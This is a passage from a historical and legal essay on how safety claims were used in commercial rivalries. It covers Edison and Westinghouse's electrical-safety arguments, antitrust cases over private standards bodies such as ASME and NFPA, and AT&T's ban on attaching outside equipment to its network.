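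Westinghouse objected to the position of the electrodes. An ounce of lead, he wrote, can strike a person in a hundred places without permanent injury, but it kills if fired into a vital part. He had a point about accidents, because a lineman usually touched a wire with his hand, and the current had to pass through his skin and along his arm. The objection is weaker for the electric chair, since an executioner can choose where to put the electrodes. The December tests were reasonable evidence that alternating current could kill a prisoner but poor evidence about the danger of street wires.

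Westinghouse made bad claims of his own in the same letter. He said that people in ordinary health could withstand more than 1,000 volts without permanent inconvenience, and described a wireman who had touched live wires for three minutes and then gone back to work. People do sometimes survive such shocks, but survivors' stories don't show how many others died. He also argued that alternating current was safer because direct current decomposes tissue. Direct current can do chemical damage, but electric shocks usually kill by causing fibrillation, which alternating current does more easily.

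### The two systems in the street and the house

Westinghouse put 1,000 volts on his street wires and 50 volts or less inside houses. Edison used 110 volts for his lamps, with up to 220 between the outer wires of his three-wire system. The next table uses the earlier resistance of 1,000 ohms for each system and for a typical arc-light circuit.

| System and place | Voltage | Current through 1,000 ohms | Fibrillation possible from |
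|---|---|---|---|
| Arc lights, direct current, street | 2,000 | 2,000 mA | 140 mA |
| Westinghouse, street | 1,000 | 1,000 mA | 40 mA |
| Westinghouse, house | 50 | 50 mA | 40 mA |
| Edison, street and house | 110 to 220 | 110 to 220 mA | 140 mA |

Edison's street wires were much safer to touch than Westinghouse's. Indoors the difference was fairly small, and both men exaggerated how safe their wires were. Edison wrote that a person could barely detect the current from 220 volts, and Westinghouse wrote that nobody touching his household wires would notice anything. Both claims could be true for someone with dry fingers, but not for someone with wet hands, who couldn't have let go of Westinghouse's wire.

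Westinghouse's household figure also depended on the transformer. If the insulation between its two coils failed, the street voltage could reach the lamps. Westinghouse told the *Evening Post* that this could never happen "by any possibility", but no one could guarantee that insulation would never fail. Engineers can greatly reduce the danger by connecting the household side to the earth, so that a fault sends current into the ground and blows a fuse.

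Insulation on the street wires was a more immediate problem. On October 14, 1889, the New York Health Department tested nine circuits, four underground and five on poles, from what Brown called the city's best-equipped alternating-current station. All nine had shown very high insulation in earlier tests, but the department still found leakage, which led its inspector to call for a ban on high voltages. Some of this leakage may not have come from defects, because a small alternating current flows between a wire and the earth even when the insulation is sound. The two store a little charge between them and release it each time the current reverses.

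A system's voltage is a poor guide to its fire risk, because low-voltage wires must carry more current to deliver the same power. Edison himself said that when some of his company's underground conductors crossed near William and Wall Streets, they melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones within three or four feet, at only 110 volts. Westinghouse told newspapers about fires that direct-current equipment had started. But neither man's examples include the number of fires per lamp or per building, so they don't settle which system was worse.

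### Which current killed people?

The best list of deaths comes from Brown, who opposed alternating current. In October 1889 he sent Edison details of 18 deaths he had learned of since July, including one from 1881. He attributed ten to alternating current, two to pulsating current and one to either type. He didn't name the current in the other five cases, but four involved Brush equipment and one a Thomson-Houston arc line, so most were probably arc-light accidents. Up to eight of the 18 deaths may therefore not have involved alternating current.

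Six of the people on the list died in New York, all between September 8 and October 12, 1889. Brown blamed alternating current for five of these deaths, including Feeks's, and did not say which current killed the sixth, a lineman for the Brush company. Arc circuits had probably caused most of the deaths that began his campaign in 1888, so both kinds of current were killing people in New York.

The attribution of Feeks's death is doubtful because nobody established which company's circuit killed him. Westinghouse apparently blamed direct current, but the evidence for this is an anonymous satire of his views, now among Edison's papers with the *Telegram from Samuel Insull to Alfred Ord Tate* (1889). In the satire, Westinghouse's own linemen find that his current was responsible and disconnect the wire, but because the piece is hostile to him, it is weak evidence of what they did.

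Brown told Edison that alternating current had greatly increased the death rate. His totals for all electric lighting were 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. But these are counts, and calculating a rate would require the miles of wire or the number of lamps on each kind of circuit. Electric lighting of every kind was spreading in those years, and Brown heard about a larger share of accidents once he had asked the whole country to report them. He thought even his longer list included little more than half of the deaths.

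Brown's claims were weakest when he blamed deaths on a particular company. He claimed that Westinghouse's systems had killed 30 people, but the trade journal *Electrical Engineer* investigated and could attribute at most two of the deaths to them. Hughes reports that Westinghouse's own agents, who had an obvious interest in a low number, found only one death that alternating current might have caused. In his *Letter from Harold P Brown to Westinghouse Electric Co* (1889), Brown said that one of the company's electricians, a Mr. Stillwell, had publicly admitted knowing of at least three, but even if Stillwell did say so, three is a tenth of Brown's figure.

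### Edison and Westinghouse in the North American Review

Three days after Feeks died, the editor of the *North American Review* asked Edison for three or four hundred words on how to avoid the dangers of street wires. In telegrams that Edison copied into his *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to North American Review* (1889), the editor warned that if the article missed the next issue, the public would probably have forgotten too much to give Edison's words full weight.

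Edison wrote that continuous current below 200 volts was harmless and that alternating current at 1,000 volts or more meant instantaneous death. As proof, he cited nearly one hundred deaths, which he called an unanswerable argument. The number probably came from Brown, who sent him a list of deaths that October at his request. If so, it included arc-light deaths, which aren't evidence that alternating current was more dangerous.

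Most New Yorkers wanted the wires underground, but Edison argued that burying them would make them more dangerous. He wrote that nobody would try to make a city's nitroglycerine factory safe by putting it underground. No known insulation could hold a high-voltage current for long, he argued, and moisture and gas would degrade it faster below the street. When the insulation failed, the current would arc to telephone and low-voltage lighting wires in the same conduit. Those wires would carry it into houses, where people handled their appliances freely because they thought them safe.

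Edison had identified a real fault in the plan to put every kind of wire in one conduit. But that was a reason to use separate conduits and better cable, and he dismissed separate tubes within the same conduit without testing them. He also left out the main benefit of burial, which is that a pedestrian or a telegraph lineman can't accidentally touch a cable beneath the pavement. His own company had buried miles of conductors in New York. Their low voltage made a fault much less dangerous to customers, but the accident at William and Wall Streets showed that a buried network could fail violently without injuring the public.

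Edison also told readers that alternating current had no safe form and that his company would never sell an alternating system with his consent. But on October 30, while the article was in preparation or in press, he advised the company to offer alternating equipment as much like Westinghouse's as possible, although he wanted to avoid actually selling any (*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Edison General Electric Co*, 1889). He explained that if the designs were the same, condemning the company's own equipment would also condemn Westinghouse's, whereas if they differed, the public would simply see two competing alternating systems.

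On December 1, the *New York Times* reviewed Westinghouse's reply together with the article it answered, according to The Westinghouse Legacy. Westinghouse pointed out that his household voltage was lower than Edison's. He also said that streetcars and gas lighting had killed 87 people in one year and electricity only five, and that alternating current had killed nobody at home.

Westinghouse's figures were a better reply than his claims about surviving 1,000 volts, but they didn't address Edison's comparison of the two currents. The five deaths also understated the danger by then, since Brown's list has six for New York in about five weeks. And far more people used streetcars and gas than electric light. The gas deaths are the most useful part of the figures, because many people who couldn't afford electric light would go on burning gas. Edison admitted that high voltage saved money on copper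 and land, but he didn't count this as a reason to allow it. If cheaper electric light replaced enough gas lamps, a ban on alternating current could have led to more deaths.

### Could better equipment make it safe?

Edison was right that alternating current is more dangerous than direct current at the same current or voltage, and that New York's overhead wires were a serious hazard. But his claim that high-voltage alternating current always kills at once was false, since Kemmler survived his first shock in the electric chair.

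Edison's proposed limits also favoured direct current by more than the difference in danger could justify. He would have allowed direct current of up to 600 or 700 volts, although 600 volts would drive 600 mA through the man with wet hands, twice the current that has an even chance of causing fibrillation. Dividing Edison's limits by the IEC's ratio of 3.75 gives an equally risky limit of about 160 to 187 volts for alternating current. Westinghouse's street wires were above that limit, but his household wires were well below it. But Edison said it was difficult to name any safe voltage for alternating current and that he would like to prohibit it.

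Better insulation, separate underground cables, protected transformers and automatic cut-offs answered most of his practical objections, although none of them made 1,000 volts safe to touch. Hughes records that Franklin Pope, an engineer who had championed alternating current and worked for Westinghouse, died in an accident with it in 1895. But these measures made it much harder to touch a high-voltage wire by accident, and companies could adopt all of them while continuing to sell alternating current. Power companies still run it through streets at thousands of volts.

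Edison recommended New York's inspection of steam boilers as a model for regulating electricity. The New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* (1889) reports that by mid-October the president of the city's Board of Health had come to a similar view and wanted an ordinance to control the strength of the current, with thorough inspection. But steam at a boiler's permitted pressure could still kill anyone it escaped onto, so inspectors made sure that the boiler could contain it. Edison wanted electrical pressure low enough to be harmless on contact, which nobody demanded of steam.

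## How have firms used safety committees to shut out competitors?

Boiler inspection, Edison's model for regulating electricity, later came to depend on a code written by a private body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). By 1982, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the code. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes a similar one for electrical wiring, the National Electrical Code. A firm can cheaply raise a rival's costs if a few dozen engineers, or a few hundred voters at an annual meeting, will declare the rival's product unsafe.

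Three companies that believed this had happened to them took their cases as far as the US Supreme Court, in 1961, 1982 and 1988.

### How a private code gains the force of law

State legislatures usually pass a short statute telling builders to follow the National Electrical Code rather than write their own wiring rules. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Marvin Frankel, who represented a steel company, said that 26 states had adopted the Code word for word and 19 with amendments. He added that 232 municipalities used it unchanged and 256 had amended it, changing an average of only eleven of its 114 articles.

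The NFPA revises the Code every three years, and one of the justices asked whether each new edition became law automatically. Frankel didn't know, but he assumed that legislators looked through the 700-page Code each time and decided they couldn't improve on it.

The Code would matter even without these statutes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that testing laboratories, insurers, inspectors, contractors and distributors treat it as the measure of acceptable wiring. A builder may therefore avoid a product the Code leaves out, even in a town with no electrical law.

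The people who write these codes mostly work for the firms that have to follow them. In 1982 ASME had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes and standards, and volunteers from industry and government did much of the work. The boiler code alone ran to some 18,000 pages, and ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions about it a year. It could hardly have answered them without people who worked with boilers every day, and nearly all of those people worked for manufacturers, insurers or large users.

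NFSA (2025), the trade association for American fire sprinkler firms, counted over 90 of its members and staff on NFPA technical committees. They know a great deal about how sprinklers fail, and their industry's sales depend on when the codes require sprinklers. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), an engineering ethics article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, defends such participation as ethical and valuable, provided that the committee balances the interests represented on it and its members disclose their own interests and act in good faith.

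### Radiant Burners and the missing seal

Radiant Burners, of Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested burners for safety, utility and durability in its own laboratories and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice and didn't get the seal.

The company sued the association and ten of its members. Six made gas burners, two ran pipelines and two distributed gas in northern Illinois. In its complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) said the association included practically all of the public utility companies. It alleged that the tests had no objective standard and that its competitors influenced the results. It also claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than models the association had approved, and just as durable.

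Radiant Burners also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the association's seal, so the burner was useless even to homeowners who trusted it. If the association had only withheld its seal, those homeowners could still have bought and used the burner.

Two lower courts dismissed the case before trial. The court of appeals reasoned that the public had not been harmed, because the company had not alleged facts showing that sales of gas burners had fallen appreciably or that buyers had lost a better product. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids some agreements whether or not the plaintiff can prove wider harm, and the Court held that a joint refusal to supply gas was one of them. It did not matter that the company was so small that its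 destruction would hardly affect the economy.

The U.S. Supreme Court let Radiant Burners continue its lawsuit, writing that the company couldn't sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if its customers couldn't get gas. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the justices didn't decide whether the tests were unfair or the burner was safe.

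The ruling also did not settle how to tell a refusal that protects customers from one that shuts out a competitor. A gas utility would have good reason not to supply a burner if the laboratory had found that it might fill a house with carbon monoxide. A court can only tell the two kinds of refusal apart by examining how the laboratory reached its result, which nobody had yet done in 1961.

### Hydrolevel and the letter its authors answered

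If the water in a heating boiler gets too low, the boiler can overheat or explode. A low-water fuel cut-off prevents this by stopping the fuel. ASME's code required the device to act when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the boiler's glass gauge.

McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a smaller company, Hydrolevel, entered it in the mid-1960s. Hydrolevel's version waited briefly before cutting off the fuel. A delay can be useful because water in a boiler moves about, and a brief dip in its level needn't shut down the heating. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won the business of Brooklyn Union Gas, an M&M customer for several years.

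John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (Blackmun, 1982) describes how James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and how James and Hardin then helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. They worded the letter in a way they thought would produce the answer no.

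Another M&M vice president signed the letter. ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, as they did with any question about his part of the code. He had helped write the question, and he answered it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee, which the rules allowed if he called the reply unofficial. A full-time ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery on April 29, 1971.

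Hardin wrote that a cut-off had to operate immediately when the water reached the lowest visible level. He added that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water wouldn't fall to a dangerous level before the device operated.

The court of appeals noticed that Hardin's conclusion didn't follow, because an installer can allow for the delay by mounting the device higher. Suppose the water in a boiler never falls faster than an inch a minute and the device cuts off the fuel after a 15-second delay. If the installer mounts it a quarter of an inch above the lowest visible mark, the fuel will stop by the time the water reaches that mark. Hardin had described a real hazard, since a delay is dangerous if the installer ignores it, but he had treated a mounting problem as a defect in the device.

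M&M told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed ASME's code. Hydrolevel learned about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. In June 1972 ASME's boiler committee replied that it did not intend to prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the original letter. At James's suggestion, it added a warning that the fuel had to be cut off before the water dropped out of sight in the gauge.

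The added warning was accurate, and ASME could reasonably have given it to anyone installing a delayed cut-off. But a competitor had written it, and it concerned the feature that distinguished Hydrolevel's product, which customers continued to resist even after the correction.

In 1974 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Hydrolevel's difficulties, and ASME investigated. Its investigators decided that its officials had all acted properly, because they never found out that James had helped to write the original question. His role became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

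M&M's parent company and another defendant settled, so the Supreme Court had to decide only whether ASME was liable for what James and Hardin had done. ASME argued that it had neither approved their conduct nor gained from it. Blackmun, writing for five justices, held that this was no defence. He reasoned that customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME, and that ASME had let Hardin speak in its name. He added that if the society could avoid liability by not knowing what its officials were doing, it would have less reason to supervise them.

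Justice Lewis Powell and two others dissented. Powell objected that ASME answered tens of thousands of questions a year, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed a nonprofit organisation to damages that could cripple it. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed that ASME should pay, but for a narrower reason. ASME itself had proposed the instruction telling jurors they could hold the society liable if it had later adopted its officials' conduct, and the jury still found for Hydrolevel.

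The majority thought ASME was in the best position to stop this kind of abuse, and the history supports that. Even requiring somebody else to approve Hardin's answer might have exposed the faulty reasoning. But Blackmun, writing for the majority, noted that the case did not involve a "good-faith interpretation of an ASME code reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". The justices left open the harder question of what would happen if a committee had honestly and sensibly misjudged Hydrolevel's device.

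### How steel companies voted out plastic tubing

Electricians run wires through the walls of large buildings inside tubes called conduit, and for many years the National Electrical Code had allowed steel conduit. Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, made conduit from polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a plastic, and asked the NFPA to add it to the Code's 1981 edition. Without that approval, Carlon couldn't sell it in most places.

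An expert panel rejected Carlon's proposal, then later approved it. The proposal still needed a simple majority at the NFPA's annual meeting in May 1980. Any of the association's 31,500 members who had belonged for at least 30 days could attend and vote.

Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, signed up 155 people for the meeting, including executives, employees, sales agents and a sales director's wife. Other steel companies brought the steel side's total to 230 votes. According to Case Briefs Co's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, a summary for law students, the companies paid over $100,000 for their voters' membership, registration and attendance.

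Carlon lost by 394 votes to 390. Only about one member in forty voted, so the steel companies' recruits cast more than half of the winning votes despite being less than 1% of the membership. If five of them had stayed at home, Carlon would have won. The companies had spent about $435 on each recruit.

Carlon appealed to the NFPA's Standards Council and then to its board of directors, and finally asked for a temporary amendment to the Code. It lost each time and sued in October 1981.

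Frankel, Allied's lawyer, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the jury had found the vote to be a substantial factor in keeping the tubing out but had also found that it had not determined the outcome. The jury agreed that Carlon had received "a full and effective appeal", but it also found that Allied had subverted the NFPA's process and was liable for unreasonably restraining trade. It awarded Carlon $3.8 million, as Judge Lumbard noted in the court of appeals, and antitrust law tripled that to $11.4 million.

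These findings can be reconciled, because an appeal can be open and fair and still leave a company worse off for having to make one. After the members decided against Carlon in May 1980, it had to persuade the board to overturn their decision, while steel remained the approved product. If Carlon had won, its opponents would have had to persuade the board instead.

### Was it lobbying?

The trial judge threw out the verdict because he thought Allied had a right to do what it did. He relied on a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court protected a railroad association's publicity campaign against trucking companies. The railroads had disguised their material as the work of ordinary citizens and civic groups. Justice Hugo Black considered this reprehensible, but he ruled that the Sherman Act doesn't cover attempts to influence legislation, even when a business makes them to hurt a competitor. Lawyers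 call this rule the Noerr doctrine, after the trucking company in the case.

Under this rule, the Edison side's campaign for state voltage limits would probably have been safe from an antitrust suit, however misleading it was. Frankel argued that Allied deserved the same protection. The railroads had only hoped that the public would pressure legislators, whereas the NFPA's text became law almost unchanged. He reasoned that if the railroads' indirect method was lawful, Allied's more direct one must be too.

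The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. According to the Court's official summary, Justice William Brennan's opinion treats the NFPA as a private association whose members include competitors with economic reasons to hold each other back. The members don't become legislators just because legislatures copy their work. People expect partisanship in politics, but they rely on a standards body because they expect its decisions to be nonpartisan.

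Allied had followed all of the NFPA's rules, but Brennan didn't think this was enough to make its conduct lawful. Codes can help competition by letting buyers trust a product they can't test for themselves. That benefit depends on safeguards against members who stand to gain from excluding a rival, so following an association's rules doesn't make those members' conduct lawful if the rules lack such safeguards.

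Many of the governments whose laws Allied said it was trying to influence objected to how it did so, which also weakened its claim to be petitioning them. The list of counsel in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) includes lawyers for about two dozen states, among them New York, California and Texas, who urged the justices to rule against Allied. The federal government took the same side, and the Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* shows that it had also filed a brief in the court of appeals.

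The ruling applies at least where a company with money at stake takes part in a private body's decision, and it concerns only sales lost because insurers, inspectors and others voluntarily followed the Code. The justices left in place the immunity for anyone who persuades a government to restrict a product.

Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. He worried, reasonably, that the threat of antitrust damages would make people less willing to speak frankly about dangerous products in bodies like the NFPA. An engineer at a steel company may sincerely believe that burning plastic will kill people, and may know more about it than anyone else in the room. His employer's lawyers may still tell him to keep quiet if a jury could later find that his advice was part of a conspiracy, exposing the company to $11.4 million in damages.

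Brennan answered that Allied remained free to present accurate scientific evidence to the NFPA and argue from it forcefully. The distinction between presenting evidence and recruiting voters fits the facts of the case well, because Allied's recruits had come only to vote. Without them, the meeting would have lost no information about fires. But a company could also send one expert to speak and fifty employees to vote, and the expert's evidence might be correct. The ruling gives that company good reason not to send the fifty employees and much less reason to keep the expert from speaking, although a cautious lawyer might advise doing both.

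### What the Code did about toxic smoke

The steel companies' warning had a scientific basis. PVC contains chlorine, and burning it releases hydrogen chloride, a gas that injures the eyes and lungs. Opponents of plastic conduit were especially concerned about high-rise buildings, where toxic fumes could reach people still many floors from the street. Frankel told the justices that both lower courts had acknowledged scientific evidence that the tubing was hazardous, and that remaining doubts about its safety were a serious consideration when the NFPA's directors refused the temporary amendment.

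Plastic tubing had its own safety advantage because it doesn't conduct electricity. If a damaged wire touches the inside of a steel tube that isn't properly grounded, the whole tube can become live. A properly grounded steel tube carries the fault current away, which trips the breaker. To decide which product was safer, the NFPA would have had to compare deaths from smoke with deaths from shocks and electrical fires in the kinds of buildings where electricians would use each one.

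The plastics industry was preparing its own case. At a meeting whose minutes are in ToxicDocs, an online archive of industry documents, H. F. Van Der Voort of Carlon reported on the fight over the Code. Another speaker suggested that the industry's PVC Safety Group produce brochures and possibly a "white paper" explaining the toxicology of burning PVC in layman's terms. The companies best placed to study the smoke from PVC had as much to gain from reassuring findings as the steel companies had from alarming ones, though the suggestion isn't evidence that anyone meant to mislead the public.

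The NFPA admitted the tubing to the 1984 Code, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. Frankel presented this limit as proof that the concern was genuine, and it does support the steel companies' point about tall buildings. It gives much less support to their votes, which kept the tubing out of the 1981 edition for buildings of every height.

The NFPA later relaxed the restriction. *NFPA Board Hears Appeals*, an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, describes a rule allowing plastic tubing and rigid plastic conduit in restaurants, hotel meeting rooms, dining facilities and church chapels. Electricians had to put them inside walls or above suspended ceilings whose surfaces could hold back a fire for about 15 minutes. The article describes these as the traditional places for the tubing in high-rise construction, so by then the Code also allowed it in tall buildings. The 15 minutes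 give people time to leave before the plastic starts to burn, which deals with the danger of smoke without banning the material.

Allied still opposed the new rule and appealed to the NFPA's board to delete it, as did Alflex Cable. In what appears to be the same dispute, an appellant named Bravin then took his case to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, complaining that the NFPA's board had not listened to anything he said. ANSI left the Code in place, as the title of EC&M's *NEC Survives ANSI Appeal* indicates.

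This history suggests that plastic tubing was acceptable with conditions, and that the steel companies were right about one of them. It can't show how many people the tubing would have killed if the NFPA had approved it without restrictions in 1980. No court tried to answer that question in *Allied Tube*. Courts in the earlier cases hadn't tested Radiant Burners' product either, or measured whether boilers with delayed cut-offs exploded more often. Judges asked how the firms had behaved, so Allied could lose even if it was right about how dangerous PVC was.

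### Do the present safeguards work?

The NFPA later made packing a meeting harder. According to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas*, a voter must have been a member for 180 days before the meeting opens, compared with 30 in 1980. This stops a company from enrolling new voters when it learns only a month before the meeting that it is about to lose. It does less to stop a company that plans ahead, because the Code appears on a fixed three-year schedule and membership costs little compared with the sales at stake.

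Members also know in advance what they'll be voting on. At its annual meeting, NFPA (2024) considered only motions it had certified beforehand, in a published order. Advance notice gives both sides time to prepare their evidence, which would have helped Carlon, but it also gives them time to organise. Before the 2025 meeting, the sprinkler association NFSA sent its representatives a guide with its positions and voting recommendations. This is lawful and open, and sprinkler firms may well be right about fire safety, but members who vote as their trade association recommends aren't weighing the evidence independently.

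Some companies would prefer to keep commercially important questions away from the full membership. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Concerns intensify over looming vote to mandate limited combustible cable use* describes a proposal to require a more fire-resistant and expensive kind of data cable in some spaces. Corning and other companies wanted a committee to decide because they thought too much was at stake for a floor vote. An NFPA official replied that debate among the members had been part of the process since 1896.

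A committee is harder to pack, because the organisation chooses its members. ANSI's rules for safety standards normally prevent any one category of interest from holding more than a third of the seats. But the categories are broad, such as manufacturers, users and insurers. On a committee of 18, manufacturers could hold six seats, all of them filled by companies that make steel conduit. The committee would meet the balance rule even though nobody on it had a commercial reason to defend plastic conduit.

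Disclosure wouldn't have been enough to protect Hydrolevel. ASME knew that James worked for M&M, but not that he had helped write the letter. A rule keeping him out of decisions about a competitor's product would have been more useful, as would having an uninvolved member check any answer that could make a product unsaleable. Both are inexpensive, but a society that receives 20,000 questions a year would need a way to find the few that matter commercially.

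In the ANSI dispute, Cote, an NFPA representative, defended the Standards Council's power to overrule its panels on appeal. He argued that without it the association couldn't police its own process "as the antitrust laws require". An independent council can undo a packed vote, and it also lets rival companies argue openly in the panels without carrying all the legal risk of the final decision.

But appeals usually concern procedure, and they take time. After several motions on electric-vehicle charging failed at the 2025 meeting, Rodney McGee, who chairs standards work on vehicle charging at the engineering society SAE International, appealed to the council. He argued that the decision departed from the NFPA's regulations, style manual and guide for participants, according to *Standards Council Meeting August 18th*. The jury thought Carlon had an effective appeal, but its tubing still stayed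 out of the Code until 1984.

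## How was AT&T's claim that outside equipment endangered the telephone network tested?

Allied Tube had to win a vote to keep plastic tubing out of an electrical code, but the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) wrote its own rule keeping other firms' telephones off its lines. The rule was part of AT&T's tariff, the list of charges and conditions that a telephone company files with its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Customers could attach "no equipment, apparatus, circuit or device not furnished by the telephone company", and AT&T could cut off service to anyone who broke the rule.

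Before 1956 AT&T had a monopoly on long-distance service and ran local service for more than 80% of the country's telephones. Regulators accepted this. The ban on "foreign attachments" gave AT&T a second monopoly, over the telephones themselves, which it had kept since Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired, as Judge Oakes recounted in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983). AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and AT&T rented it to customers. Around 1970 a home telephone rented for about $1.25 a month, or $15 million a year for every million telephones. Offices rented larger systems, including private branch exchanges (PBXs), switchboards that could connect up to several thousand telephones.

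AT&T defended the ban by arguing that badly made equipment could send a dangerous voltage down the line to a repairman, let one customer hear another's conversation, or cause wrong numbers and wrong bills. It also argued that a company responsible for the whole network had to control everything connected to it. An engineer can check the first argument by testing a device, but the second would justify banning even a device that had passed every test.

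### Hush-A-Phone and the cupped hand

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone and enclosed the speaker's mouth, so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Its maker had been selling it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. In December 1948 the maker complained to the FCC that AT&T was telling sellers and users that the tariff prohibited the device.

AT&T claimed that the Hush-A-Phone's clumsy cup would make people leave their telephones off the hook more often. The FCC found this "largely conjectural" and didn't rely on it. AT&T had better evidence that the cup muffled speech. When a user pressed it to his face for the greatest privacy, the loss was as much as 13 decibels, so only about a twentieth of the sound power got through. According to History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry, AT&T argued that anyone in the country might receive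 a call from a Hush-A-Phone user, and that a poor call was a form of harm.

The FCC accepted this in December 1955, but a federal appeals court overturned its decision the next year. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*, didn't dispute the measurement but pointed out that the muffling affected only the two people on the call. AT&T also had no objection if a customer got the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which was at least as likely to distort the voice. He concluded that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

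Bazelon also noticed that the delay hurt Hush-A-Phone. AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while Hush-A-Phone needed the FCC's permission before selling a competing device. The FCC had taken four years to decide after hearing the final arguments, and some of Hush-A-Phone's distributors had already given up.

### Carterfone and the missing evidence

The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not injure its staff, its equipment or the public's telephone service. AT&T's new tariff permitted some devices for the customer's convenience but still prohibited anything that joined a telephone line to another communications system.

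That ruled out the Carterfone, which let a person with a mobile radio talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. An operator at the radio's base station placed a telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle. The device passed the conversation between the two systems through sound and magnetic fields, with no wire to the telephone line. It also switched the radio to transmit whenever the person on the telephone spoke. Its Texas inventor, Thomas Carter, had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966.

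AT&T had very little evidence against the device. The FCC's hearing examiner found that, apart from one trivial incident, the device had worked without causing technical problems. AT&T relied mostly on its argument about responsibility for the whole system. It also argued that independent manufacturers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete.

The examiner wanted to permit the Carterfone but keep the general ban, because he feared serious harm to the national network. The FCC struck down the ban. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, wrote that nobody had shown that the risk the examiner feared was substantial. AT&T could set reasonable standards for attachments and revise them whenever it improved the network, and owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

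Johnson also rejected the excuse that AT&T hadn't known the Carterfone was harmless. AT&T had banned it without considering its effect, so knowing would have made no difference. AT&T had also argued that connecting a private system it couldn't control by definition degraded telephone service, however good the connecting device was. No test of the Carterfone could have refuted this argument, so it was useless as evidence of danger.

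### The box that customers had to rent

AT&T now had to replace its ban within months. It considered certification, under which any manufacturer could sell equipment that met published technical standards, but chose to require a "protective connecting arrangement". This was a box, often called a coupler, that AT&T installed between its line and the customer's equipment. The coupler limited the signals the equipment could send and usually did the dialling as well. AT&T charged the customer a monthly fee for it.

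AT&T had some respectable reasons for preferring couplers to technical standards. Its staff thought bad installation or maintenance could do as much damage as bad equipment, and they feared antitrust suits if AT&T decided which competitors' products passed. But an internal task force had already examined couplers in early 1968. Although AT&T had asked it for the strongest possible case against letting customers own their equipment, the task force called a coupler a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" and recommended technical standards.

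The coupler's price supports the task force's description. A coupler cost about $6 a month, or $72 a year, while renting a telephone from AT&T cost about $15 a year. Even someone who got a rival's telephone for free would have paid nearly five times as much to use it as to rent AT&T's. Litton Systems, which sold office telephone systems, claimed that couplers raised costs by 8 to 20% for its PBX customers and by 18 to 35% for customers with smaller systems. Litton was suing AT&T when it made this claim, but customers who used AT&T's own equipment did not have to pay the charge. This is a clear case of raising rivals' costs, since AT&T also collected the money.

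Couplers could also make customers suspicious of the equipment that required them. Litton compared itself to a foreign carmaker that can sell in America only by putting a giant fire extinguisher in every trunk. Two Atlanta hotels used the same brand of PBX, but only the one that bought it from the manufacturer, rather than leasing it from AT&T, needed a coupler. The hardware was equally safe in both hotels, though AT&T could reply that it maintained the leased equipment itself.

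Opponents told the FCC that AT&T was still assuming outside equipment was harmful, because its tariff barred customers from using even harmless dialling equipment of their own. The FCC let the tariff take effect but withheld its approval. Johnson dissented, according to the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968).

### What a bad telephone could do

The FCC then asked for an independent technical study. *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), by the National Academy of Sciences, concluded that uncontrolled connection could cause harm. The Academy's panel identified four faults to guard against: dangerous voltages, signals that were too strong or at the wrong frequencies, poor electrical balance, and faulty control signals.

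The danger to life was that a badly built device could connect a pair of telephone wires to the household supply, whose 110 volts of alternating current can kill a person with wet hands. Telephone workers used their bare hands to splice cables containing as many as 2,700 pairs of wires, because the wires were too fine to handle in rubber gloves. The study's technical chapter, *Transmission and Protection Considerations* (National Academies Press), explains that the protective devices on telephone lines usually wouldn't operate at 110 volts.

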